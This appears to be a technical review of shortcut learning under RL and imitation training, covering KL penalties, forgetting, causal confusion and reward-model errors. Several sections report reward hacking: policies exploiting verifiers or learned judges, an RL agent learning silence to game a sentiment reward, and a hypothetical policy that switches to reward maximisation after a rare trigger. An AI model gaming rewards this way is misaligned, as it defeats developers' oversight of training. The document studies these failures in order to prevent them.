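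If the demonstrators all use the shortcut, use of the intended method falls from 2% to about 0.01% by t = 5 and keeps falling. RL would eventually have corrected this because the shortcut fails one time in ten, but imitation doesn't learn from those failures. Discarding the failed demonstrations wouldn't help, because the successful ones used the shortcut too. The outcome of imitation depends on the demonstrators, while that of RL depends on the model's starting habits and how often each strategy works.

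All this assumes that the demonstrations show which strategy produced them, which may be true of worked solutions but often isn't of bare answers. When both strategies would have produced exactly the same text, imitating it strengthens both equally and leaves their starting ratio unchanged, just as a tied reward does.

### What the equation leaves out

*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the replicator equation because it is easy to solve, but points out that standard RL training doesn't follow it. Networks store raw scores, called logits, and convert them to probabilities. Under the replicator equation, each strategy's logit grows at a rate set by its reward alone. Under ordinary gradient training, it grows at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄), where p_i is the strategy's probability, r_i is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. Because of the factor p_i, a rare strategy's logit grows slowly even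 when the strategy always succeeds.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in this version, strategies that earn less than the maximum reward eventually disappear. They also prove that among strategies that tie for the maximum, the one that starts out most likely keeps increasing its lead, so a tie now favours the shortcut.

Their equations also make the correction far slower. Under them, the shortcut in the example above overtakes failure at t ≈ 3.6. The intended method then shrinks from 2% to about 0.3% before it recovers, and it overtakes the shortcut only after t = 4,000. The two versions measure time differently, so it is fairer to compare ratios. The second overtaking comes about 15 times as late as the first in the idealized version and more than 1,000 times as late under their equations. With the intended method at 0.3%, a group of eight attempts would include it only about 2% of the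 time, so a real training run could easily end before the intended method overtakes the shortcut.

A more basic limit is that the strategies share nothing in either version. In a real network, the shortcut and the intended method use many of the same features, such as those for reading the question and laying out an answer. Rewarding one therefore changes the other, and we can't predict the direction from the equations. The equations also keep success rates fixed, whereas a real model gets better at a method by practising it. That could let the intended method catch up much sooner, or let the model refine its shortcut until it hardly ever fails. A real model can also use the shortcut on some prompts and the intended method on others, which is probably the most common case.

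### Whether the cheap feature has the head start

The example assumes that the shortcut has a tenfold head start. Some evidence suggests that easily extracted features do get a head start. Hermann and colleagues found a preference for them in networks trained on labelled examples. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar under RL. They trained small image-reading agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. The object's colour and shape both identified the goal perfectly, so an agent could earn the same reward by using either one.

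They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. In about 90% of the pairs held out from fitting, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach first more often. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour did, with the cross shape strongest and the colour black weakest.

The order of training also mattered. When an agent learned a second goal that shared a feature with the first, it relied more on the shared feature and much less on the new one. If that carries over to language models, a shortcut learned early could hinder learning of the intended method more than the shortcut's head start alone would suggest, because the model already has a feature that earns the reward.

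However, these agents were small networks trained from scratch, and shape was no more a shortcut than colour. In a pretrained language model, the cheap feature may be the intended method, as Morris and colleagues' gains from training just 13 parameters suggest. The developer would then want RL to strengthen the model's existing tendency to use that method.

So the premise has to be checked for each task. A developer could count how often the starting model follows the cue, and how often it gives the right answer, on prompts where the two disagree. The premise is also more about networks than about reward, because networks prefer easy features when trained on labelled examples too.

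### The case that reward narrows the search

The opposing argument is that training through a reward can narrow the set of policies a model might learn. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2025) compare two ways to use a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers, which developers often have. Developers can train the model on the pairs directly, or first train a reward model on them and then run RL against it. The second method can't add information about what people prefer, because the reward model learned everything from the same pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the two methods reach the same result if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. In practice, however, the second method usually works better.

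To measure the difference, they trained Pythia models to summarize text, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) both offline and online. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The offline version used human preference pairs. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model trained on the human pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the resulting models' summaries with summaries written by people.

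| Training | Win rate, 1.4-billion-parameter model | Win rate, 2.8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |

Offline and online DPO started from the same SFT model and trained for the same number of steps. The smaller model reached 52.2% after a second pass of offline DPO, and 59.3% when online DPO followed the first pass instead.

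One proposed explanation is the generation-verification gap, which means that for many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. Most people, for example, can recognize a good summary more easily than they can write one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so the reward model learns a simple rule that fits the preferences. RL then searches only among policies that do well by that rule. Offline training chooses among all policies, including many that fit the same preference pairs without following any simple standard of quality.

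Several results fit this account. When Swamy and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of several summaries, a small reward model did about as well as a large one, but a larger summarizer improved the results. This suggests judging summaries is easier than writing them. They also tested other explanations, including that online training helps just by supplying more examples. If so, nearly tripling the number of prompts should have helped more, but it raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%.

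They then looked for tasks without the gap, where online training should lose its advantage. With two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, it added only 1.3 points (21.9% to 23.2%). In another test, the score was the word overlap with a reference summary that the model couldn't see. Judging well would then require knowing the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Online training didn't improve the score, which was 0.354 before and 0.352 after. This last result is weak support, because a reward model can hardly learn to match a text it never sees, and a poor reward model would make online training useless under almost any explanation of its usual advantage.

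Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) directly challenge part of the account in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. A model trained directly on preferences can also score answers, based on the probability it gives each one. Such implicit reward models often judge answers less well than separate reward models do. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the greater difficulty of learning to generate good answers as well as recognize them.

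Razin and colleagues proved that a model can learn to judge in this way without learning to generate. They then trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward model judged 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model, but it couldn't produce any valid routes.

Their own explanation is that implicit reward models depend more on wording because they learn by changing the probabilities of particular tokens. In one experiment, they trained implicit and separate reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both kinds were perfect on the original answers. On paraphrases, the separate model was still perfect, while the implicit one, which had learned the words rather than the agreement they expressed, was right only about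 2% of the time. However, when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code, the implicit models did as well or better.

Neither study compares RL with plain imitation of example answers (SFT), so their results apply to SFT only by analogy. SFT also raises the probabilities of particular tokens, so it could plausibly create a similar dependence on wording.

When shortcuts are the concern, the argument about simple verifiers also depends on whether the simplest rule that fits the data is the right one. A program that checks a mathematical answer has the correct rule built in, but a learned reward model has to infer its rule from examples, and a cue that matches people's preferences 95% of the time may be much easier to detect than quality. If the reward model learns that cue, RL will narrow its search to policies that exploit it.

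## What does staying close to the starting model prevent?

Staying close to the starting model mainly prevents a fine-tuned model from losing skills it already had. It doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts, because if the starting model already uses one, the fine-tuned model can stay close and keep using it.

Developers can keep a model close to the starting model by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, with a coefficient β that sets the penalty's strength. RL also tends to keep the model close without a penalty, because it trains on answers that the model already produces. Lambert calls this effect implicit regularization.

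### The distribution a penalty aims for

The penalized objective, E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀), is a sum over answers:

Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))].

At the best π, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to π(y|x) must therefore be the same for every answer:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − β = constant.

Solving for π(y|x) gives the reweighted starting model mentioned earlier,

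π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers a and b to the same prompt, Z cancels out:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. It also explains why developers need a penalty. Without one, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward is perfect, and the model's writing loses its variety.

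In the earlier example of three strategies, the starting model used a shortcut 20% of the time and the intended method 2% of the time, so the prior odds are 10 to 1 for the shortcut. The shortcut succeeds 90% of the time and the intended method always succeeds, so the evidence favours the intended method by a factor of exp(0.1/β), which is only 2.7 at β = 0.1 but 148 at β = 0.02. The last column gives the KL divergence from the starting model in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

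| β | Shortcut | Intended method | Failing strategies | KL(π*‖π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 4% | 59% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 79% | 21% | 0% | 1.58 |
| 0.043 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.07 |
| 0.02 | 6% | 94% | 0% | 3.53 |

A strong penalty preserves the starting model's tendencies, good or bad. If the common strategy were instead honest work and the rare one a trick that always wrongly passes the verifier, the numbers would be the same, and with β = 0.1 the model would do the honest work 79% of the time.

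The table also matches the idealized race from the previous section, with 1/β in place of time. For example, unpenalized training stopped at t = 50 gives the same distribution as the optimum for β = 0.02. A penalty and early stopping are equivalent in this model and seem similar in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often give much the same results as stopping at the same KL divergence. Penalties can achieve a higher measured reward in training, but not a higher true reward.

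The formula gives only the target, and some ways of training toward it may work better than others. One technique is to periodically reset the reference model in the penalty to the current model. The optimum after k rounds is the same as for a single round with penalty β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that both methods reached similar scores from the reward model, but training with resets led to a significantly higher true reward.

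### A limit on distance, not direction

In the same example, switching entirely to the shortcut moves the model ln(1/0.20) = 1.61 nats from the starting model. Switching entirely to the intended method moves it ln(1/0.02) = 3.91 nats, so the penalty is more than twice as large.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees that a model rarely exploits the verifier only if the reference model rarely does so and the KL bound is small. If the reference model exploits the verifier in 1% of its answers, a bound of 0.1 nats allows the trained model to do so in up to about 8%, and a bound of 1 nat allows up to about 36%.

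A penalty for moving away from the starting model may do little to prevent reward hacking when a learned judge provides the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge that gave scores without reasoning first, using penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied the penalty for a 1-billion-parameter summarization model. A stronger penalty kept the model closer to its starting point but reduced exploration. Suppressing only the updates where the reward model was unreliable led to a higher peak in true reward, at a moderate distance from the starting model.

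### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues studied how RL stays close to the starting model without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and they trained a robot model to pick up a can. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. In mathematics and chemistry, SFT used correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

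A model that learns more of a new task usually forgets more too, so comparing one run of each method could be misleading. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached. With RL, scores on the old tasks barely changed as the new skill improved. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old skills, most sharply in mathematics. In chemistry, SFT had the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

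To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used ParityMNIST, a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A small network is given a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, which involves classifying pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on only the digits and measured forgetting by the loss of accuracy on clothing. RL rewarded any digit of the right parity. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

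Forgetting followed nearly the same curve for both methods when plotted against KL(π₀‖π), measured on the new task. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while no measure of how far the weights had moved had an R² above 0.58. In the language models, the fit with KL had an R² of 0.71.

This correlation doesn't show that KL divergence causes forgetting, or that RL is special. Two further experiments on the toy task are more informative. In one, the researchers calculated the label distribution closest to the starting network's that included only correct labels. Suppose the network is shown a 4 and assigns 30% to "4", 15% to each other even digit and 10% to the odd digits together. The closest correct distribution drops the odd digits and scales up the rest in proportion. SFT on labels drawn from such distributions caused less forgetting than RL. In the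 other experiment, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

So at least in this task, SFT caused more forgetting because of its labels, not because it trains by imitation. Experiments with language models partly support this. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on the answers that GRPO had produced during training. These models improved slightly less than the RL models and forgot only slightly more.

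Imitation training can also use an explicit penalty. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) added a small KL penalty to SFT and mixed in stand-ins for earlier training data. The models learned the new task as well as they did under ordinary SFT and, on average, forgot less than a seventh as much.

### Close examples may not be enough

Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments is harder to reconcile with RL's Razor. They had the starting model answer each training question five times, kept the correct answers and used them for SFT. A lemma in Shenfeld and colleagues' own paper proves that, of all the distributions that always succeed, this kind of filtering gives the one closest to the starting model. If RL's Razor is right, a model fine-tuned on these answers should therefore forget very little.

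After SFT on its own answers to MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen-2.5-1.5B lost an average of 14.0 points on other tasks, compared with 0.5 points under RL. It lost 11.9 points after SFT on examples from a much larger model, so using its own answers did not reduce forgetting. A lower learning rate did, but it also kept SFT from matching RL on the new task.

A likely explanation is that a few sampled answers poorly represent the distribution they came from. Two passes at a high learning rate can fit the model to the exact wording of those answers and move it well past the nearby target. ParityMNIST has only ten possible labels, so this problem would hardly arise there. Fresh samples helped in the language models. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of every pass through the data, SFT on them matched or exceeded ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting.

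### Own answers or negative examples?

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effect of training on the model's own answers from the effect of making wrong answers less likely.

| Source of answers | Only reinforces correct answers | Also pushes wrong answers down |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

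1–0 REINFORCE amounts to online rejection sampling, which is SFT on the model's own latest correct answers. SimPO raises the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one, where both answers come from other models. The two on-policy methods retained old skills about equally well and stayed much closer to the starting model than SFT did, while SimPO behaved like SFT. So the source of the answers mattered and the negative examples apparently didn't, though the comparison covered only one task and one 3-billion-parameter model.

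Chen and colleagues found much the same with larger models and other tasks. They removed GRPO's group baseline, and separately its KL penalty.

| Llama-3.1-8B trained on | Forgetting after SFT | After REINFORCE without a baseline | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 27.8 points | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 38.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Countdown (arithmetic) | 36.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

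A negative figure means performance on the other tasks improved. REINFORCE produced smaller gains than GRPO, especially on Countdown, where it gained 7.5 points and GRPO gained 60.4. Part of its low forgetting may therefore come from having changed the model less. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

This result seems odd because RL is usually described as mode-seeking, and a method that concentrates on part of the target might be expected to lose old skills. Chen and colleagues explained it with a simulation that used one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single curve, RL had to move it from the old position to the new one, and forgot slightly more than SFT. When the model already had two curves, RL could move one and leave the other in place, while SFT took probability from the old curve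 to cover the new target. But RL also forgot when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, offer a different explanation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images on seven datasets in sequence. After the last one, its accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT, while the GRPO model still scored 93.0%. Shenfeld and colleagues say the paper attributes this difference to negative examples, but its June 2026 version attributes it to GRPO skipping questions on which every attempt earns the same score, while SFT learns from all questions.

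The evidence that staying close to the starting model prevents forgetting is mixed. When Lai and colleagues dropped the questions that the model never answered correctly, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, although those questions should have contributed almost nothing to training. They also used a learning rate for RL that was one tenth of SFT's, which could account for some of RL's stability.

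The two explanations overlap because an on-policy method can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives, so it automatically skips questions that are too hard. 1–0 REINFORCE also skips them. So although the four-way test counts against negative examples as the cause, it doesn't separate the effect of on-policy sampling from the effect of leaving out hard questions.

Lai and colleagues also found some use for an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without it, GRPO's average accuracy on the seven datasets fell only from 60.0% to 59.5%, but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image, the score when the model wrote out its reasoning was 74.2% without the penalty and 88.5% with it.

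### How well KL predicts forgetting

The relationship between KL and forgetting is weaker outside the original study. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. RL usually had both the smaller KL and the smaller loss of skills, but KL poorly predicted which of two SFT runs would cause more forgetting. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B on MMLU, SFT on the model's own answers had a KL of 3.0 and SFT on another model's answers had a KL of 9.2, yet the model forgot more after the first. The same model reached a KL of 34.9 after RL on Countdown but lost less than a point. KL for a whole answer tends to grow with the answer's length, so figures from different tasks may not be comparable.

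*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested whether forgetting increases with KL divergence from the starting model, using two datasets that teach models new facts. A larger KL divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on the other. Each correlation came from only six models, too few to show whether the relationship holds.

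Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger shift on a new task disrupts old skills. They found that RL left the model's internal representation of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs nearly unchanged, with a similarity of 0.94 to the starting model, compared with 0.56 after SFT. They also ruled out a popular alternative explanation, that RL causes less forgetting because it changes few weights. The apparent sparsity came from a low-precision number format that rounded small updates to zero. In a more precise format, RL changed weights throughout the model and performed just as well.

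### The closest solution may be the shortcut

RL's Razor is about forgetting, not reliance on misleading cues. Its central claim even gives some reason to worry about shortcuts, because the successful policy closest to the starting model may be one that uses them.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward and under idealized conditions, RL converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. In the three-strategy example, suppose the shortcut always works on 90% of the prompts and always fails on the rest, and the model can tell which are which. Where both the shortcut and the intended method work, the closest successful policy uses them in the starting model's ratio of 10 to 1. On the other prompts, it uses only the intended method. It therefore takes the shortcut on about 82% of prompts while earning full reward, but it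 would fail wherever the shortcut stopped working in a way not seen in training.

Actual training could favour the shortcut even more than the proof implies. In the proof, each update fits the model completely to the reweighted answers, whereas ordinary training takes one small step at a time. Barzdukas and colleagues showed that small gradient steps widen the lead of whichever tied strategy starts ahead.

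### Simple behaviour costs little KL

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that when the starting model imitates people who would never do the undesirable thing, a penalty for moving away from that model protects less than it seems to. An imitator has seen only finitely many examples, so it can't rule out everything those people would never do. It must give some probability to behaviour it hasn't seen, and RL can find that behaviour.

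Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives a pattern with an n-bit program a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose one program predicts the demonstrators well, and a second is the same except for a 30-bit instruction to switch to maximizing reward once some unprecedented event occurs. The second program has at least 2⁻³⁰ of the first's prior weight. Since the event has never happened, both programs predict the past equally well, so past data doesn't change the ratio of their weights. When the event does occur, an RL agent can adopt the second program's behaviour with a KL divergence of about 30 bits (21 nats) from the imitator, however long it goes on acting that way.

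No real language model is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. The Mixtral base model played a student in a written conversation, and an RL agent that started from the same model played the teacher. The agent earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a fixed limit on the agent's total KL divergence from the base model.

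With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model gave more silence a high probability, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it did this less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

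Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total budget in nats rather than the average per token. A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens sounds tight because it averages less than 0.1 nats per token. But when the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, which lowered the average further, empty replies were at least as common.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was simple and earned a high reward, but contrary to the theorem, the reward was not the reason it was simple. The evidence also comes from only six trained agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little. Still, the result applies directly to shortcuts. If a model already follows a shortcut in one answer out of 100, it can follow it every time with a KL divergence from the starting model of at most ln(100) ≈ 4.6 nats per answer, even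 if the answer runs to thousands of tokens.

The proposed remedy is a reference model that assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible account of the demonstrators' behavior, and that asks for help when those accounts disagree. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build one for language models.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

A KL penalty can also fail when the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as true usefulness plus an error. It proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no gain in usefulness.

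For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Errors above 10,000 then occur in one answer out of 100 million. A policy that produces them in one answer out of 1,000 raises the average reward by at least about 10, while diverging from the starting model by only 0.01 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million in one answer out of 100,000, the gain is the same and the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. In the other 99,999 answers, the model behaves exactly as before.

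When errors are light-tailed and unrelated to usefulness, this can't happen, and loosening the penalty makes the model more useful. Two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but using the best one in 1% of answers would have increased the divergence from the starting model by over 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The errors of real reward models probably depend on the quality of the answer, though, so light tails don't guarantee a good result.

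Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α), with α > 1.

At α = 2, the penalty is about 4.6 nats for both policies in the example, so pushing the errors further into the tail no longer reduces the penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors. In their experiments, it also kept the measured reward closer to the true reward than KL did.

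A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 avoids this failure because no answer can earn an enormous score. It does not prevent ordinary shortcuts, since an answer that uses one still gets a 1 if it passes.

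## How does imitation pick up shortcuts?

Imitation picks up shortcuts because a model can lower its loss by using any feature that predicts the demonstrator's next action or token, whether or not the demonstrator used that feature. A long demonstration provides a dense signal, with thousands of targets, but if a shortcut predicts nearly all of them, training on them strengthens the model's reliance on the shortcut.

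Some of the resulting failures are specific to imitation and appear when the model starts to act and its own actions change what it sees. RL tends to correct these because the model trains in the situations its actions create. Other failures come from narrow training data, and a model trained with RL on the same data would probably have them too.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One sees only the road, while the other also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both reach a low training loss, but only the network without the dashboard drives well, because the one with it has learned to brake when the light is on.

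The brake light predicts braking because braking lasts a while. A driver who braked a moment ago has turned the light on and is probably still braking. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the network itself brakes, so a network that relies on the light never starts braking.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Networks given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. In an earlier driving experiment in a video game, a network that saw the car's past positions also predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.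 Testing on held-out demonstrations therefore can't reveal this kind of shortcut, and choosing the model with the lowest validation loss can mean choosing the worse driver.

A policy that matched the driver in every situation the driver reached would never leave those situations, so it would drive just as well on the same roads. The brake-light policy goes wrong when braking begins. These moments are too rare to affect the loss much, but they determine whether the car stops.

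### Testing the policy by running it

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose begins by training one network with randomly hidden inputs, so that it contains a policy for every subset of the input variables. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, 14 variables give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets. The remaining problem is to find the subset that the expert actually used, and they tried two ways of doing so:

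- **Environment reward.** Run the policy for one subset, add up the reward for the whole episode, and repeat with other subsets. A linear regression then estimates how much each variable helps.
- **Expert queries.** Collect situations in which the policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do there, and keep the subset that best predicts the answers.

With reward, agents identified the right variables in both control tasks within tens of episodes and played better in all three Atari games. Expert queries helped in the control tasks but not in the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with an expert is an imperfect proxy for scoring well.

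This result counts against a simple version of the claim that sparse reward causes shortcuts. One total reward per episode was enough to remove a shortcut learned from a much denser loss. Choosing among 16,384 subsets takes only 14 bits, and reward could supply them because the shortcut fails when the policy acts. However, imitation had already trained all the candidate policies, so reward only had to choose between them. Expert queries also worked in two tasks without any reward. Both methods run the policy and collect feedback on the situations it reaches.

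Some remedies need neither reward nor further help from the expert. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the system's starting state to find out which variables to hide. *GABRIL* (2025) steers the network's attention using records of where people looked.

### Repeating the last action

A policy can pick up the same kind of shortcut without a dashboard light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The driver keeps braking until the light turns green, then keeps accelerating. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only once in the recording, but on the road it would never start moving.

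Wen and colleagues expect this habit when the expert's actions change slowly and the input reveals the previous action. Two consecutive camera frames can be enough to reveal it. They trained imitators on six simulated robot tasks, then measured how well a robot's last nine actions predicted its next one. The imitators were more predictable than the experts in all six tasks. In Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

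Hiding past frames from the imitator isn't a good solution, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. In five of the six tasks, ordinary imitators did better with two frames than with one. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal features, and trained the imitator to make that network fail. The second network also received the current action, so training didn't push the imitator to discard information that the two actions share.

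In Hopper, this change made the imitator's error on held-out demonstrations about ten times larger, but its average reward rose from 293 to 683. Also limiting how much information the features could carry raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. The method needs only demonstrations, but the developer has to know which shortcut to remove.

### How errors compound

An imitator's mistakes also take it to places the expert never went. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of this can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, and a task has T steps. If it recovers from each error, it makes about Tε errors. If one error leaves it lost for the rest of the episode, every later step may be wrong too. The general bound is

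J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the total cost of an episode, π the imitator and π* the expert. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, an imitator that recovers makes 0.1 errors on average, and one that never recovers makes about 5. Doubling the length of the task raises these figures to 0.2 and about 19.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, found that more expert data didn't solve the problem in two video games. In a racing game, the expert's laps were much alike and rarely showed how to get back on course. In Super Mario Bros., the expert jumped well before each obstacle, so the imitator often got stuck against one.

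Their method, DAgger, runs the imitator, asks the expert what to do in each situation the imitator reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. After 15 rounds, the racing policy never fell off the track. The bound becomes J(π*) + uTε plus a small constant, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the imitator reaches and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. On-policy distillation applies much the same idea to language models, with a teacher model in place of the expert.

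These errors don't have to compound, though. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that when imitation uses the same log-probability loss as SFT, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. This requires that the model can represent the expert's policy, that the policies it could learn aren't too complex, and that total reward stays within a fixed range.

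The guarantee fails if the model can't represent the expert, as may happen when a small model imitates a much larger one. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that errors can then grow with sequence length even when the model could represent a good approximation. The problem affects every loss that sums separate terms for each token, including those used in online imitation, so collecting the model's own attempts doesn't fully remove it.

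### Robots that ignore their instructions

The failures so far occur in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied shortcuts that come from how people assemble the data. Open X-Embodiment contains more than a million robot recordings, combined from many smaller datasets from different laboratories. Each dataset has little variety, and the datasets overlap very little. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, three policies trained on the collection all tried to pick up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different datasets.

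Xing and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. Take two equally large datasets that have no camera viewpoints and no tasks in common. The viewpoint reveals which dataset a recording comes from, which is 1 bit of information about the task. Dividing this bit by the average of the viewpoint's entropy and the task's entropy gives

correlation = 4/(C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of the viewpoints and tasks within each dataset. With one viewpoint and one task per dataset, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 bits and the correlation falls to 1/3. But the viewpoint still reveals the same 1 bit, so variety within the datasets only dilutes the shortcut. Using the same viewpoints equally often in both would remove it.

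In simulation, they trained three kinds of policy on two such datasets, then tested them with the viewpoints swapped. More variety within the datasets and smaller gaps between them generally reduced reliance on the shortcut and raised success. But when they increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 while giving each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success in the swapped test fell to zero.

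They also fine-tuned π₀, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, to handle two objects with a real arm. Each object appeared from only one viewpoint in training, and they swapped the viewpoints for the test. People scored how strongly the robot followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.60 | 0.20 |
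| The same, plus a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two objects, plus generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object worked best, but it also brought in new demonstrations. The generated images are cleaner evidence because they changed the viewpoint without changing the robot's movements.

### Imitating written reasoning

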